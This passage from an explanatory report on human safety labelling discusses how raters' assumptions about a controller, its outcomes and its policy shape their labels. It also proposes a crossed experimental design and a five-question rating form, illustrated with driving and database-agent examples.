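Both new wordings shifted choices slightly in the intended direction, but only the shift towards partial return was statistically significant. In a version of the game where tunnels sent the van to random places, the researchers tried another question, "Which path do you prefer to start with?", to get people to consider both the rewards in the clip and where it left the van, including any luck along the way. The only significant shift was towards regret, which leaves luck out. A company that rewords its safety question should therefore check how raters understand it, for instance by showing them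 pairs of clips where the possible meanings lead to different answers.

These results, except those for the displayed numbers, come from groups of nine or ten people, and everyone knew the points for each event. They show whether people followed a particular rule, not whether the rule was a good one. Following the rule more closely didn't always help the algorithm learn. People trained on partial return gave answers that fitted the model well, but the algorithm learned poorly from them because partial returns can leave it unable to determine whether driving costs or earns money.

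Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest asking more than one question. Partial return shows that winning a lottery is better than losing, and regret shows that buying the ticket was a bad idea. A safety rater could say both that a drive ended well and that the driver should have slowed down.

Raters asked to imagine what would happen next also need to know whose behaviour to imagine. *Counterfactual-Augmented Importance Sampling for Semi-Offline Policy Evaluation*, by Tang and Wiens, studies this problem in medicine. A hospital may want to know how well a new treatment policy would work before trying it on patients. Its records cover only the current policy, so it might ask clinicians what would have happened if a patient had received a different drug. The answer depends on whether doctors would follow the new policy or the current one when treating the patient after that drug.

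Tang and Wiens tested the effect of this choice in a simulation of patients with sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The rewards ranged from −1 to 1, and a program supplied the clinicians' answers.

| Answers about other treatments | Typical error in the new policy's estimated value |
|---|---|
| None | 0.113 |
| Assuming the current policy | 0.070 |
| Assuming the current policy, then corrected | 0.028 |
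| Assuming the new policy | 0.013 |

Answers that assumed the wrong policy were better than none, but the error was more than five times as large as with the right one. The correction in the third row was

corrected answer = answer − (estimated value under the current policy − estimated value under the new policy)

The two estimates came from a rough model built from the existing records. A company can make this kind of correction only if it knows which policy its raters assumed, so it should record the policy with every label. The simulation doesn't show how accurately people would answer. Tang and Wiens acknowledge that clinicians may find it difficult or even impossible to predict the results of a series of treatments that never happened.

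### A crossed design

The most direct way to find out what raters assume is to vary one thing at a time and see how their labels change. In a crossed design, researchers vary two or more things independently and randomly assign raters to the combinations. Suppose a company shows the same clips to four groups. The figures below are invented.

| How the company describes the controller | Outcome | Clips flagged as unsafe |
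|---|---|---|
| Competent | Hidden | 20% |
| Weak | Hidden | 50% |
| No description | Hidden | 44% |
| No description | Bad outcome shown | 60% |

The first three groups indicate what raters assume when nobody tells them. If w is the weight on the weak controller, then

0.44 = w × 0.50 + (1 − w) × 0.20

which gives w = 0.24 / 0.30 = 0.8. Without a description, raters label the clips as if they put a weight of 0.8 on the weak controller and 0.2 on the competent one. If the car's real controller is competent, most of the flags in the third group come from an assumption that is wrong for this car.

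This calculation depends on several assumptions:

- Raters believe the descriptions.
- The descriptions change only how raters expect the car to behave, and not how strict they are or what they mean by "unsafe".
- Raters who get no description picture one of these two controllers or something between them.
- The share of flags rises in proportion to the weight on the weak controller.

The last assumption is the most doubtful. Suppose the risk in a clip is 12% with the weak controller and 2% with the competent one, and a rater flags anything above 10%. A rater who thinks there is a 70% chance that the controller is weak puts the risk at 9% and doesn't flag the clip, just like a rater who is sure the controller is competent. So the 0.8 summarizes how the labels behave and should not be read as the raters' probability that the controller is weak. It could arise because 80% of raters picture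 the weak controller and 20% the competent one, or because they all picture something in between. The company could find out which by looking at individual raters' labels or asking the raters directly.

The last two groups show the effect of a bad outcome, which adds 60 − 44 = 16 percentage points. The company can attribute these points to knowledge of the outcome only if it assigns raters at random and keeps the groups' materials otherwise identical, including the point where the clip before the outcome stops. The 16 points apply only to bad outcomes and to raters who get no description of the controller. A group that sees good outcomes might flag fewer than 44%.

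The 16 points may not all be bias, because a crash can be evidence of ice or of a weak controller. But if the assumptions behind the weight hold, the share of flags would rise only to 50% even if the crash convinced everyone that the controller was weak, so at least 10 of the 16 points must have another source.

The company would learn more by pairing each of the three descriptions with each of three outcomes (hidden, good or bad), which makes nine groups. If a bad outcome added 16 points whatever the description, raters' beliefs about the controller would probably not explain the effect. If it added much less when raters already knew the controller's quality, those beliefs would be a likely explanation. Simulated drives suit this test because the same scene can end either way. With real footage, the company would have to use drives that ended badly and hide the ending from some raters, or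 invent endings.

The design also distinguishes the strict rater from the lenient one, even though their labels were identical at the start of this section. If the company tells both that the driver is competent, the strict rater flags clips B and C and the lenient rater flags none. If it tells them that the driver is weak, the strict rater flags all three and the lenient rater flags only B and C.

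The groups must be fairly large. With 100 independent judgements in each, the margin of error is about 0.4 on the weight of 0.8 and 14 points on the outcome effect. With 1,000 in each, the margins shrink to about 0.13 and 4 points. The company needs many raters as well as many clips, because labels from one person share that person's strictness and so are not independent.

The descriptions should be concrete. "Starts braking 0.2 s after a hazard appears" leaves raters less to assume than "competent". Videos of past driving are riskier because they may also affect a rater's mood.

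### A form with five questions

A crossed design shows what raters assume on average, but not what a particular label means. To make each label interpretable, the form needs a separate question for each ingredient of the judgement. The table applies five such questions to the car travelling at 54 km/h, 20 m from a stopped truck.

| Ingredient | Question | Likely answer |
|---|---|---|
| Present harm | Does this frame show a collision or an injury? | No |
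| Probability of harm | If a controller that starts braking after 0.2 s stays in charge, how likely is a collision in the next ten seconds? | Unlikely |
| Severity | If that controller did hit the truck, how bad would it be? | Minor damage |
| Avoidability | From this moment, could any driver still prevent a collision? | Yes, by braking at once |
| Conduct | Has the driver done what a careful driver would do with the same information? | Can't tell |

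If the second question instead named the human driver with a one-second delay, the answer would be "almost certain". The severity would also change, because that driver would hit the truck at about 12 m/s, while the controller would hit it at less than 3 m/s if it braked a tenth of a second later than usual. Raters should therefore judge probability and severity for the same named driver.

The same questions work for the database agent at step 7, but the probability question must specify whether the agent will check the database's name again before deleting anything. The conduct question needs a written standard, such as whether a competent operator would have checked the name before selecting a database.

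Every question should include "can't tell" as an answer. Raters should answer all five before they learn the outcome, and should estimate the probability before they judge avoidability, because naming something the driver could have done may make a crash seem more foreseeable. They can then see the outcome and revise their answers, and the software should keep both versions.

The company can choose or combine answers to suit each purpose. For a method that needs only visible failures, it can use the first answer and have a computer predict the rest. To decide which scenes need a warning, it could multiply probability by severity and set one cut-off instead of leaving each rater to pick their own. A reviewer of the driver's conduct would use the last answer. If the controller improves, only the answers about probability and severity become out of date.

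Other researchers have tested parts of this approach, but no experiment has tested the proposed five-question form itself. The form also takes longer to complete. If each question takes ten seconds, labelling 1,000 clips takes about 2.8 hours with one question and 14 hours with five. A company could use the full form on a random tenth of the clips and a single question on the rest, which would take about 3.9 hours. The smaller sample would show what raters tend to mean by the single label, though not what they mean by it for each clip. Longer forms also tire people, and tired raters may start giving the same answer to everything.

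Asking for a number can also produce false precision, since a rater who enters 7% may not be able to distinguish it from 3% or 12%. When people compared the two strawberry farms side by side, Kneer and Skoczen found that counting probability ratings within five points of each other as equal raised the share of matching ratings to about 80%. They blame the on-screen slider, which made it hard to enter an exact number. Five points hardly matter when the choice is between 40% and 45%, but they are too many when a company needs to know whether a controller crashes on one drive in a hundred or one in a thousand. Broad ranges such as "under 1%" and "1–5%" would at least imply less precision. For rare events, the company should take the crash rate from test drives if it can, and use raters to judge what the tests don't cover.

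Detailed questions can also displace useful intuition. An experienced driver may feel that something is wrong before they can say what it is, and none of the five boxes lets them record that. In the delivery game, untrained people came fairly close to judging by regret, while learning to calculate it seemed to exhaust them. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest training people to judge regret quickly and by feel, but have not tested this.

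The form could keep those intuitions by starting with a quick overall verdict and ending with space for a comment. The verdict and the five answers will sometimes disagree, as judgements of rules and features did in the experiment by Balagopalan and colleagues. A rater who marks a clip "unsafe" and then reports no harm, a low probability and good conduct may have been careless, or may have noticed a cyclist at the edge of the frame that none of the questions covered. The company should ask the rater about the disagreement before deleting the label.
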